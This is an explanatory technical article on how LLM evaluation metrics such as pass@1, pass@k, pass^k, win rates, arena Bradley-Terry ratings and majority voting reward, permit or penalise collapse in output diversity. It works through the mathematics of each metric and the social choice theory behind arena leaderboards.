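# Evaluation Metrics That Reward Uniform AI Outputs, and the Alternatives

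## What these evaluations measure and what it means for outputs to collapse

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Because of this randomness, the same prompt can produce different answers.

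Developers, customers and researchers compare models using evaluations: tests with an answer key, contests in which people vote, and grading by another language model. Most of these are per-response metrics, which score each answer separately and average the scores. The average measures how good the answers are, but not how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from each other. Current models often give nearly the same answer every time to questions that have many good answers. A developer who relies on averages has no reason to fix this, and, depending on the metric, may even have a reason to make it worse.

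### One prompt, many possible answers

Take the prompt "Write a metaphor about time." Behind any one reply lies an output distribution, the probabilities with which the model gives each possible answer to that prompt. In the statistical language of *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026), a single response is one realization of a random variable. Here are two imaginary models with invented numbers:

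| Answer | Varied model | Collapsed model |
|---|---|---|
| Time is a river | 20% | 94% |
| Time is a thief | 18% | 3% |
| Time is a weaver | 15% | 2% |
| Everything else | 47% | 1% |

The mode of a distribution is its single most probable answer. Both models have the same mode, the river. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested this prompt on 25 real models, and the river was their most common theme too. The two columns differ in how much probability is on the mode. Training is mode-seeking if it concentrates probability on one or a few high-scoring answers instead of covering all the good ones. Collapse is the loss of most of the variety in the output distribution. It doesn't imply low quality, since every river metaphor might be well written.

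Metaphors are hard to count, so the cleanest measurements come from prompts that state the correct distribution. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100. Of its 200 replies, 78% were 42. They then told the model to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it answered A all 200 times. Swapping the two percentages changed its answer to B, so the instruction affected only which answer became the mode. Yet when they asked the model to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70 and 30.

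The same researchers compared three smaller models with their base versions, which had not yet had the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. A distance of 0 means the sets are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. The base versions averaged 0.19 to 0.20, and the assistants averaged 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54. Even the base versions failed on the harder targets, so the later training worsened an existing weakness. One of the assistants, from Mistral, had no training on human preferences, so preference training cannot be the only cause.

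Homogenization is the growing similarity of answers. Jiang and colleagues distinguish intra-model repetition, where one model keeps giving similar answers, from inter-model homogeneity, where different models give similar answers. Either can occur without the other. When Jang and colleagues repeated the random-number test on five other model families, the favoured numbers were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. Each model repeated itself, but the favourites mostly differed. Conversely, if ten models all had the varied distribution in the table, each would give varied answers, but a user who switched between them would find nothing new.

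To estimate an output distribution, a tester fixes the prompt and settings, samples many answers, groups equivalent ones, and counts the answers in each group. The tester needs many samples because an answer with a 5% probability appears at least once in five samples only 23% of the time, against 92% for fifty samples. Grouping the answers is harder than sampling them. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models and found no shared unit for measuring variety in text. One described a batch of stories with many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and asked whether that counts as similar.

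### Temperature

The obvious way to get more variety is to raise the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours probable tokens. The model gives each candidate token a raw score, called a logit. The software divides each logit z by the temperature T before converting it to a probability, so the probability is proportional to e^(z/T). At T = 1, the model's own probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and at T = 0 the software always picks the top one. Higher temperatures spread probability more evenly across the tokens.

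Raising the temperature (T) works when the leading token is only moderately ahead. At T = 2, two tokens whose logits differ by 3.75, the smallest gap Jang and colleagues report, have roughly an 87/13 split. Some of their gaps exceeded 14. At a gap of 14, the odds are 1.2 million to one at T = 1 and still about 1,100 to one at T = 2, the highest setting the provider allowed. Restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17, and text tends to become incoherent at much lower temperatures.

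Evaluators mostly turn the temperature down. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis, sets it to 0.6 for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and to 0 for the rest, unless the developer recommends another value. At temperature 0, the two imaginary models above would probably be indistinguishable, since both would answer with the river every time. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, notes that benchmark administrators often do not report the prompt or temperature they used.

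### How the four common evaluations work

The simplest score is pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct. It suits tasks with a checkable result, such as a calculation or a program that must pass a set of tests. Artificial Analysis counts each attempt as 1 or 0 and takes the mean. Version 5.0.1 of its main index combines nine tests, not all of them scored by pass@1. It runs each task once in four of the tests and three or five times in the other five. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Repeated runs make the average more precise. They could also show how much a model's answers vary, but that information is lost when the evaluator reports only the mean.

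A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. In each comparison, two models answer the same prompt, and a person or another model picks the better answer. Developers often compare each new model with the same baseline model on the same prompts. Evaluators can count a tie as half a win or drop it. With 60 wins, 30 losses and 10 ties, the win rate is 65% if ties count as half a win and 67% if they are dropped.

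Arena ratings extend this to hundreds of models and a voting public. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the format, in which a user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes before seeing their names. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month. By 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of its successor, Arena (2026), covered 427 models and used 9,241,799 votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns votes into ratings with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives a model with score a a probability of 1/(1 + e^(b−a)) of beating a model with score b. The fitting procedure looks for the scores that best match the recorded votes. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* adds that the site multiplies the scores by 400 and adds 1,000, only to make them resemble Elo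 ratings in chess. In November the top model was rated 1,527, seven points above the second, which predicts that it would win no more than about 51 of every 100 votes between them.

Arena works to make its ratings fair. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), it waits for at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 it began correcting one stream of votes for a bias towards the answer on the left. But that correction applies to a single comparison, and a vote carries no information about what either model would have written on a second try.

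An AI judge is a language model that grades answers in place of a person. Zheng and colleagues described three versions, in which the judge compares two answers, scores a single answer, or grades with a reference solution. Their best judge, GPT-4, agreed with human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when the researchers swapped the order of two very similar answers, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. One remedy is to run both orders and count a win only if the verdicts match. Evaluators now also use several judges. For one of its office-work tests, Artificial Analysis draws each verdict from a panel of three models made by different companies. Neither practice changes the judge's prompt, which contains a question and one or two answers, so a river metaphor gets the same grade however often it appears in other answers.

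Practitioners know that a single answer can mislead. One researcher whom Reif and colleagues interviewed recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand, hundreds of times, to see ChatGPT's rarer responses.

### Rewarding, permitting and penalising collapse

Suppose two models give answers that are equally good on average, but one varies its answers and the other has collapsed. A metric rewards collapse if the collapsed model scores higher, permits it if the scores are equal, and penalises it if the collapsed model scores lower.

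Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent*, a test of 80 data-analysis tasks with five attempts at each, reports three figures from the same data: pass@1; pass@5, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once; and pass^5, the share that it solves on every attempt. A hypothetical varied model might have an even chance of solving each task on each attempt, while a collapsed model that does the same thing every time might always solve half the tasks and never solve the others.

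| Score | Varied model | Collapsed model | Effect on collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% | Permits |
| pass@5 | 97% | 50% | Penalises |
| pass^5 | 3% | 50% | Rewards |

The headline figure for this test is pass^5, which seems a sensible choice for software that people want to rely on at work. It rewards consistent success but doesn't require uniform wording, so five correct analyses that take different routes still earn full marks.

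When a metric permits collapse, collapse can happen without anyone noticing. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title phrase for any failure during which the measurements look the same as they would in a healthy system. One of its examples, from work by Pandey, is a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of its output fell by a factor of 6.5. This single case doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does show that accuracy can stay flat while outputs lose much of their variety.

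The remedy depends on whether the metric permits collapse or rewards it. An evaluator can keep a metric that permits collapse and add a separate measure of variety. If the metric rewards collapse, the two measures will conflict, and someone has to decide how much each one counts. Whether win rates, arena ratings and AI judges reward collapse depends largely on the raters' preferences. A model gains nothing by always answering with the river metaphor if raters like all competent metaphors equally, but doing so raises its score if they like the river even slightly more than the alternatives.

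### When sameness is wanted

None of this makes variety good in itself. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Output Homogenization is Task Dependent*, sort prompts into eight categories according to what, if anything, ought to differ between two answers:

| Kind of task | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Which correct answer |
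| Random generation | Roll an imaginary die | The outcome |
| Problem with one solution | Count the divisors of 196 | The method |
| Open-ended problem or design | Design a comfortable, energy-saving room | The solution |
| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell a riddle | Plot, genre, tone and the like |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | The point of view |

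Forcing variety on the first category introduces errors. Jain and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and found that high temperatures and general instructions to be diverse produced, on average, about two different answers to questions with a single correct one, so at least one of the two had to be wrong. A metric that penalised sameness on every prompt would therefore reward errors. When the researchers specified which kind of difference suited the task, three commercial models went back to giving one answer per factual question.

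The two categories below it look alike but differ in whether the task has a correct distribution. Each face of a die should come up one sixth of the time, so a model that always rolls a four is wrong. The request for a Spanish-speaking country doesn't specify how often each country should appear, so always replying "Mexico" may be dull, but the prompt alone doesn't make it a fault.

Jain and colleagues do not present their table as complete, and it has no row for safety rules, which belong with the facts. A model that refuses a request for help with a weapon 99 times in 100 has a 63% chance of complying at least once in 100 independent attempts. Repeated attempts help when the task is a hard math problem and someone can check the answers. An approach with a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. If all 100 attempts repeat the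 same line of reasoning, the chance stays close to 2%.

Contested questions are less clear-cut. A model could give different opinions to different users, perhaps in proportion to how common each opinion is in some population (distributional pluralism). Or it could give everyone the same fair summary of the main positions. Sameness is much less worrying then than when every user gets the same side of the argument.

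In creative work, how much collapse matters depends on how many answers people collect. Someone who asks a model for one metaphor about time is satisfied with a decent comparison to a river, but a teacher whose thirty students all asked the same model gets that comparison thirty times. Five of the 13 researchers interviewed by Reif and colleagues similarly collected many answers, generating datasets by repeatedly sending a model one open-ended prompt, such as a request for a film review. Overly uniform output was a serious problem for them, even if each review was good.

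## Mathematics: which scores are highest for a model that always gives one answer

A metric's formula partly determines whether it rewards or penalizes collapse, regardless of the raters or models involved. A four-line proof shows that, on a per-response metric, no model can beat one that gives a single well-chosen answer to each prompt. This applies to pass@1, AI judges that grade answers one by one, and win rates against a fixed rival. Some metrics that score several attempts together are exceptions.

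### Averages of separate scores

Fix one prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that a model gives answer y, and let s(y) be the score that answer y earns on average. The model's expected score is a sum over all possible answers:

S(π) = Σ π(y) · s(y)

This function is linear in the output distribution, meaning it multiplies each output's probability by a fixed number and adds up the results. Suppose we blend two models by flipping a fair coin before every answer to decide which model gives it. Under a linear metric, the blend scores exactly halfway between the two models. Its answers may be far more varied than either model's, but the added variety doesn't raise or lower the score.

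The proof runs as follows.

1. Let y* be an answer with the highest score.
2. No answer scores more than s(y*), so S(π) is at most Σ π(y) · s(y*).
3. The probabilities add up to 1, so that sum equals s(y*).
4. A model that always answers y* scores exactly s(y*), so no output distribution can do better.

A test score is an average over many prompts, and the same steps apply to each prompt. Therefore, some model that gives one fixed answer per prompt gets the highest possible score on the whole test.

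Suppose a judge scores the metaphors about time from the two imaginary models, giving the river 8.0 out of 10, the weaver 7.9, the thief 7.8 and everything else 7.5. The varied model, which uses the river in 20% of its answers, averages 7.71. The collapsed model, which uses it in 94%, averages 7.99, and a model that always uses the river averages 8.00.

The proof shows only that at least one fixed answer gets the highest possible average score, so a model that repeats a different answer can score lower than a varied one. If the judge gave the river 7 and every other metaphor 8, the varied model would outscore the collapsed model, 7.80 to 7.06. But a model that always wrote about the thief would score 8.00 and beat both. A linear metric therefore penalises collapse only when the model collapses onto a poor answer.

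The proof also assumes that s(y) doesn't depend on the model's other outputs. A judge who had read 29 river metaphors might give the thirtieth a lower score, and the proof would then no longer apply. Ordinary evaluations satisfy this assumption because the judge scores each output without seeing the others.

For pass@1, s(y) is 1 if the answer y is correct and 0 if it isn't, so the expected score is the total probability the model assigns to correct answers. For a mean judge score, s(y) is the judge's average grade for y. Random noise in the grades averages out, but any consistent bias stays in s(y).

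Win rate takes one more step. Suppose the rival gives answer z with probability ρ(z), and a rater prefers y to z with probability P(y beats z). Answer y then has its own win rate:

W(y) = Σ ρ(z) · P(y beats z)

As long as the rival doesn't change, W(y) is a fixed number for each answer y, and the model's win rate, Σ π(y) · W(y), is again linear in π. If preferences run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, changing the rival can change which fixed answer is best. But against any one rival, no mix of answers has a higher win rate than the best fixed answer.

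The answer with the highest win rate need not have the best mean score. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) gives an example with two options. One always scores 0, and the other scores 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise, for a mean of −1.1. Win rate favours the second option because it wins nine comparisons in ten, and win rate doesn't measure the size of each win or loss.

### Ties, and what breaks them

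When several answers tie for the top score, any mixture of them also gets the top score. If the question asks for a Spanish-speaking country, a model that always names Mexico gets 100% on pass@1, and so does a model that picks evenly among all the correct countries, so pass@1 neither rewards nor penalizes collapse here.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way of training models on mathematics and code, rewards a model whenever an automatic checker accepts its answer, so its objective is the same as pass@1. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that any distribution that puts all its probability on correct answers maximizes this objective, whether it uses one of them, all of them equally, or something in between. Yu proves a similar result for training on comparisons, where the expected update is zero if all the answers a model gives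 have the same fixed reward. Even when the objective doesn't favor one correct answer over another, a model can lose variety because chance imbalances can grow during training.

Exact ties are common when the score can only be 0 or 1. They are much easier to break when people or AI judges choose between two good answers. Suppose raters pick a river metaphor over any other 52% of the time and have no other preferences, and the rival model never uses the river. A model that always uses it then wins 52% of comparisons, and a model that uses it less often wins fewer.

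| Model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Varied (river 20% of the time) | 50.4% |
| Collapsed (river 94% of the time) | 51.9% |
| Always the river | 52.0% |

If the preference shrank from 52% to 50.1%, always giving the river would still be the best policy. A weaker preference reduces how much a model gains by collapsing to one answer, but complete collapse still scores highest, however weak the preference is.

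Developers who train on preferences usually soften this with a penalty for moving away from the original model. For a common form of the penalty, *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) shows that the best distribution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(W(y)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where β is the strength of the penalty. Answers with equal win rates keep their original proportions relative to each other. If the original model is the varied one, the 52% preference raises the river from 20% to 23% at β = 0.1, to 65% at β = 0.01, and to practically 100% at β = 0.001. Zhang and Ranganath tested all three values, among others. However, the penalty is part of the training objective, and a win rate measured after training doesn't include it.

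### The argument that only win rate will do

Zhang and Ranganath also make the most ambitious case for win rate. They ask which evaluations of a model follow from preference data alone, meaning prompts, pairs of answers and the rater's choice from each pair. They call an evaluation "grounded" if it meets two conditions.

**Preference-consistency** concerns the simplest case, where there is one prompt and the model and its rival each always give one fixed answer. The evaluation must then equal h(p), where p is the probability that raters prefer the model's answer and h is some strictly increasing function, so a more preferred answer gets a higher value.

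**Prevalence-consistency** concerns mixtures. Suppose a model draws its answers from source 1 with probability a and from source 2 with probability b = 1 − a. Writing φ for the evaluation, the condition is

φ(a · source 1 + b · source 2) = a · φ(source 1) + b · φ(source 2)

The same rule must hold for mixtures of prompts and for mixtures of the rival's answers.

They prove that an evaluation meets both conditions if and only if it is the average of h(p) over the prompts, the model's answers and the rival's answers. If h(p) = p, this is the ordinary win rate. Other choices of h can rank answers differently. Suppose one answer beats the rival's two equally common replies with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, while another beats each with probability 0.58. Ordinary win rate favours the first answer, 0.60 to 0.58, but averaging the logarithms of the probabilities favours the second, because logarithms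 penalise low win probabilities more heavily.

There is a good case for both conditions. Without preference-consistency, a model could get a high value while giving only answers that raters dislike. Without the rule about the model's own answers, an evaluation could weight answers by something other than how often users would see them. This happens in practice when developers check whether a model ranks a fixed list of answer pairs correctly. Zhang and Ranganath describe a model that correctly ranks a good answer above a slightly worse one but assigns most of its probability to a third answer that is far worse than either. The model does well on the list even though users would usually get the third answer.

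Other familiar scores need assumptions that the data may not support. For example, average reward fits the framework only under the Bradley-Terry model. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C about 78% of the time, but the actual rate may be different.

But prevalence-consistency is the linearity assumption, and the proof depends on it. The first condition fixes the value of every single-answer model. Every other model is a mixture of single-answer models, and the second condition, prevalence-consistency, sets the value of a mixture to the average of its parts. Zhang and Ranganath write in the appendix that this condition forces linear aggregation. So the theorem can't show that variety has no value, because it assumes that a set of answers has no value beyond the average of its members.

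Whether to accept that premise depends on what the answers are for. An average over single answers is a reasonable summary for someone who asks once. But suppose the teacher with thirty students wants as many different good metaphors as possible. A model that always writes about rivers supplies one, as does a model that always writes about thieves. A blend of the two will almost certainly supply both, so the teacher is right to score it two. Prevalence-consistency requires a score of one, the average of the two models' scores.

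Weighting each answer by its frequency is sensible, but the equation also requires that nothing else count. Zhang and Ranganath are still right about the data, because a vote between two single answers contains no information about the value of a set. An evaluator who rejects the premise therefore has to collect a different kind of judgement or decide independently what variety is worth.

Two recent papers on training give examples of scores that don't rely on the premise. Lochab and colleagues measure how much probability a model still places on correct answers after an adversary disables up to a given number of them. With four correct answers and one disabled, a model that spreads its probability evenly across the four keeps 75% of it, while a model that always gives one answer can lose all of it. They prove that the even spread is the unique best policy by this criterion.

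*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole group of answers at once. It represents each answer's meaning as a vector, and the score is higher when the vectors of correct answers point in different directions. A group of m entirely distinct correct answers scores m · log(1 + η), where η is a constant, and m identical ones score log(1 + ηm). With η = 1 and eight answers, the scores are 5.5 and 2.2. Wrong answers add nothing. How well such a score works depends on whether the vectors capture the differences that matter, a problem that averages of separate scores don't have.

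### A model that is 60% sure

The scores in use for mathematics and code are simpler, and several already use more than one attempt. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a model assigns probability 0.6 to A being right and 0.4 to B. Suppose these probabilities are accurate, so A is right on 60% of many such questions. On each attempt, the model independently outputs A with probability q, which can be anything from 0 to 1 even though the probability it assigns to A being right is fixed at 0.6.

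| Score | Expected value | At q = 1 | At q = 0.6 | Best q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) | 0.60 | 0.52 | 1 |
| pass@2 (at least one right) | 0.6[1 − (1 − q)²] + 0.4[1 − q²] | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.6 |
| Both of two attempts right | 0.6q² + 0.4(1 − q)² | 0.60 | 0.28 | 1 |

At q = 1 the two attempts are always identical, so all three scores are 0.60. At q = 0.6 both attempts are right 28% of the time, both are wrong 24% of the time, and they differ the other 48%, when exactly one is right. The three scores differ only in how much credit they give for that 48%. Pass@2 gives full credit, for a score of 0.76. Pass@1 gives half, for 0.52. Requiring both attempts to be right gives none, for 0.28.

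Here, a blend of two models chooses between them afresh on each attempt. Pass@2 is concave in the output distribution, so a blend scores at least the average of the two models. The both-right score is convex, so a blend scores at most the average. The four-line proof also works for convex scores: any output distribution is a blend of single-answer models, so its score can't exceed their average, which can't exceed the score of the best one. With a concave score, a blend may score higher than every model in it.

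The difference between linear and convex scores is clearest when the model assigns probability 0.5 to each of two answers. Pass@1 is then 0.50 however the model divides its samples between them. Pass@2 is 0.75 for an even split and 0.50 for a fixed answer, while the both-right score is 0.25 and 0.50, respectively. A convex score such as both-right can therefore reward collapse to one answer even when a linear score such as pass@1 is the same either way.

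In the table, pass@2 is best when the output frequency equals the belief. That may make pass@k look like a test of whether a model's beliefs are accurate, but the match disappears as k grows. The expected value of pass@k in this example is 1 − 0.6(1 − q)^k − 0.4q^k. Setting its derivative to zero gives

q / (1 − q) = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/(k − 1))

As k grows, the exponent shrinks towards 0, the right-hand side approaches 1, and the best q approaches one half.

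| k | Best q | pass@k at best q | pass@k at q = 0.6 | pass@k at q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.879 | 0.875 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.600 |

For a more confident model, the best output frequency understates its confidence by more. If the model is 90% sure of A, it maximizes pass@10 by outputting A only 56% of the time. At k = 2, the best output frequencies match the model's beliefs only because there are two possible answers. With three answers and beliefs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best frequencies for pass@2 are about 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03. Unlike a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, pass@k rewards hedging rather than accurate beliefs.

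Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*. If p_i is the probability that the model's i-th most likely answer is right, and the model gives that answer with probability π_i, the expected score over N attempts is 1 − Σ p_i(1 − π_i)^N. They derive an upper limit on the probability the best policy can put on its most likely answer, and this limit falls as N rises. For a single attempt, the best policy puts all its probability on that answer.

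### What pass@k leaves out

Pass@k rewards spread only when the model is unsure which answer is right. If ρ is the total probability of giving a correct answer to a question, then, as Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, write it, the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k

Pass@k depends only on ρ, the total probability that the model gives to correct answers. A model that always says Mexico has ρ = 1 and a perfect pass@k for every k, just like a model that uses every Spanish-speaking country. Pass@k therefore permits collapse among correct answers, as pass@1 does. To reward variety among correct answers, a metric has to count the distinct ones, as the teacher did.

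Across a whole test, pass@k is higher when success is spread over many questions. Chen, Raventós and colleagues illustrate this with two questions. One model always gets the first right and the second wrong, so it scores 50% however many attempts it gets. Another model has a 10% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt. It scores 10% on pass@1, but overtakes the first model at seven attempts and approaches 100% as attempts increase. Dang and colleagues describe the same effect as a trade-off in which pass@k rises with a model's average success rate but falls if, at the same average, success varies more from question to question.

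Pass^k, the score for getting every attempt right, rewards the opposite. For one question it equals ρ^k. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents in simulated customer service, introduced it because such work calls for reliability. A shop can't handle a refund request five times and keep the best result. Pass@k suits tasks such as programming, where someone can run the attempts through tests and keep one that works.

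Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise a correct attempt. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested a version of Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 programming problems. It solved 37.7% of them with one attempt. With 100 attempts, at least one passed all the tests on 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers picked one of the 100 without running the tests, by taking the one with the highest average log-probability per token, they solved only 44.5%, so most of the gain from variety depended on having the tests.

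The experiments also show that the best sampling temperature depends on k. For a small model in the same family, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Tuning the temperature for pass@1 therefore tends to remove variety that would have helped with more attempts.

### Estimating pass@k

An evaluator doesn't know ρ and has to estimate it. One obvious method is to run each task k times and check whether any attempt succeeded, but the result is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead generate n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. They used n = 200 for values of k up to 100. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, their estimate for one task is

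pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct attempt. With ten attempts, two of them correct, and k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible groups contain no correct attempt, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

Substituting the observed success rate, c/n, for ρ in 1 − (1 − ρ)^k gives an estimate that is too low on average, because pass@k is concave in ρ and random errors in the observed rate therefore lower the average estimate. In this example, the substitution gives 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. The longer formula does not have this bias.

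The unbiased estimate for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k). Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that the shortcut, (c/n)^k, is too high because ρ^k is convex. With eight successes in ten attempts and k = 5, the shortcut gives 0.33 and the unbiased formula gives 0.22. The shortcut in effect draws attempts with replacement, so it can count the same success twice.

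Evaluators must compute either score for each task before averaging. For a model that always solves the same half of the tasks, averaging the success rates first would give a pass@5 of 97% instead of 50%.

These estimates need repeated attempts, which cost money. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many papers for reporting only pass@1, often from a single run. One run per task can estimate a linear score, but it can't distinguish a model that solves every task half the time from one that always solves the same half of the tasks.

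### Majority votes

Without a checker, a common way to use several attempts is to take the most frequent final answer, which scores 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, covers the case where there are only two possible answers and each attempt is independent. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves for classifiers that if each vote is right with a probability above one half, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of votes grows.

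When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with fewer than half the votes. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) shows that with many votes, accuracy approaches 1 if the model's most common answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy under voting therefore depends on how a model distributes its errors. Suppose two models each have a pass@1 of 0.40 on a question with three options. One gives each wrong option 30% of the time, and the other gives the same wrong option 60% of the time. With three votes and random tie-breaking, the first scores 0.42 and the second 0.35. With very many votes, the first approaches 1 and the second 0.

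Majority voting thus favours models whose correct answers agree and whose errors differ. It doesn't reward spreading probability over several answers in case one of them is right. In the 60/40 example, three votes score 0.53 at q = 0.6 and 0.60 at q = 1, so always answering A is still best. The advantage shrinks with more votes, and a model at q = 0.6 scores 0.596 with 101 votes. In the limit, every q above one half scores 0.60, so the metric neither rewards nor penalises collapse to A.

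Majority voting needs many votes to detect a narrow lead. The number needed to identify the top answer with 95% confidence is at most about 4 divided by the square of its lead over the runner-up, according to a rough calculation in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022). A 60/40 split would therefore need up to about 100 votes. Once the top answer is clear, more votes don't change the result, but pass@k can keep rising as further samples turn up rarer correct answers.

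*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested three models on 150 questions, with 16 responses to each. The majority answer was right 78.4% of the time, but at least one response was right 87.7% of the time. When the majority was wrong, at least one response was right in 43% of cases.

The table below classifies each score by its shape as a function of the output distribution. The last two columns compare always giving the best answer with giving a spread of answers. The first of these columns is for the case where one answer is slightly more likely to succeed than the others, and the second is for the case where several answers are equally good and certain to succeed.

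| Metric | Shape | One answer slightly likelier to succeed | Several answers certainly good |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Linear | Rewards collapse | Permits collapse |
| Mean judge score | Linear | Rewards collapse | Permits collapse |
| Win rate against a fixed rival | Linear | Rewards collapse | Permits collapse |
| pass@k, for k of 2 or more | Concave | Penalises collapse | Permits collapse |
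| All k attempts right (pass^k), for k of 2 or more | Convex | Rewards collapse | Permits collapse |
| Majority vote of k, for k of 3 or more | Neither concave nor convex | Rewards collapse, by less as k grows | Permits collapse |
| Number of distinct good answers in k attempts, for k of 2 or more | Concave | Penalises collapse | Penalises collapse |

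## Voting theory: how arena ratings treat people who disagree

The previous section treated raters as one crowd. If 52% of votes go to the river metaphor, every rater might lean slightly towards rivers, or 52% of raters might always choose the river while the other 48% never do. A Bradley-Terry fit produces the same scores in both cases, because it gives each option one score and ignores who voted. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine conflicting preferences, shows that when people disagree, this score measures how an option does on average against all the others. An option can score well without being most people's favourite.

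### What a Bradley-Terry fit computes

The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted it in eighteenth-century France. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. Head-to-head votes are enough to compute the result, because a candidate's Borda score is the share of votes it wins against each rival, averaged over all rivals. The candidates can be answers to one prompt or whole models on a leaderboard.

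*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda scores, even when voters differ in ways the data don't record. The proof assumes unlimited votes, pairs drawn evenly from all the options, and no restriction on the score each option can take. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the result's central equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

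The equation comes from asking what happens when the score of one option, y, rises slightly. The votes that y won become more probable under the model, and the votes that y lost become less probable. At the best-fitting score the two effects cancel, which happens when

average over z of 1 / (1 + e^(s(z) − s(y))) = average over z of P(y beats z)

Here s(y) is the fitted score of y, and z runs over the other options. The left side is the win rate the model predicts for y, and the right side is the actual win rate, which is the Borda score. If we also count each option as tying with itself, the left side becomes the same increasing function of s(y) for every option, so an option with a higher Borda score always has a higher fitted score.

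Now suppose 51% of voters rank A over B over C, and 49% rank B over C over A.

| Contest | Actual votes | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 51% | A wins 33% |
| A against C | A wins 51% | A wins 69% |
| B against C | B wins 100% | B wins 82% |

The Borda scores are 74.5% for B, 51% for A and 24.5% for C. B finishes first even though A, the first choice of a majority, beats it head to head. The fitted model predicts the wrong win rate for all three contests, but each answer's average win rate is exact. For example, it predicts that B wins 67% of the time against A and 82% against C, which averages to B's actual 74.5%. A is polarising, since 51% rank it first and 49% rank it last. Those last places pull its average below that of B, which everyone ranks first or second.

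C decides this outcome even though nobody prefers it to B. A would lead B by 51% to 49% without C, but including C gives B easy wins that A doesn't get. A would also lead if a site drew the two options for each vote independently and drew C less than 2% of the time. Arena doesn't pair models evenly, but its published method corrects for this, according to *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026). It weights each vote by the inverse of the chance of drawing that pair, so every pair counts equally. The ratings still depend on which models are listed. A leaderboard with several slightly worse versions of B would favour B in the same way that C does.

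The theorem suits leaderboards better than it suits reward models, the networks that developers train on preference votes to score answers. A leaderboard fits a separate score for each model, while a reward model has to score every possible answer with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which a reward model fitted this way ranks one answer below another even though every voter prefers the first.

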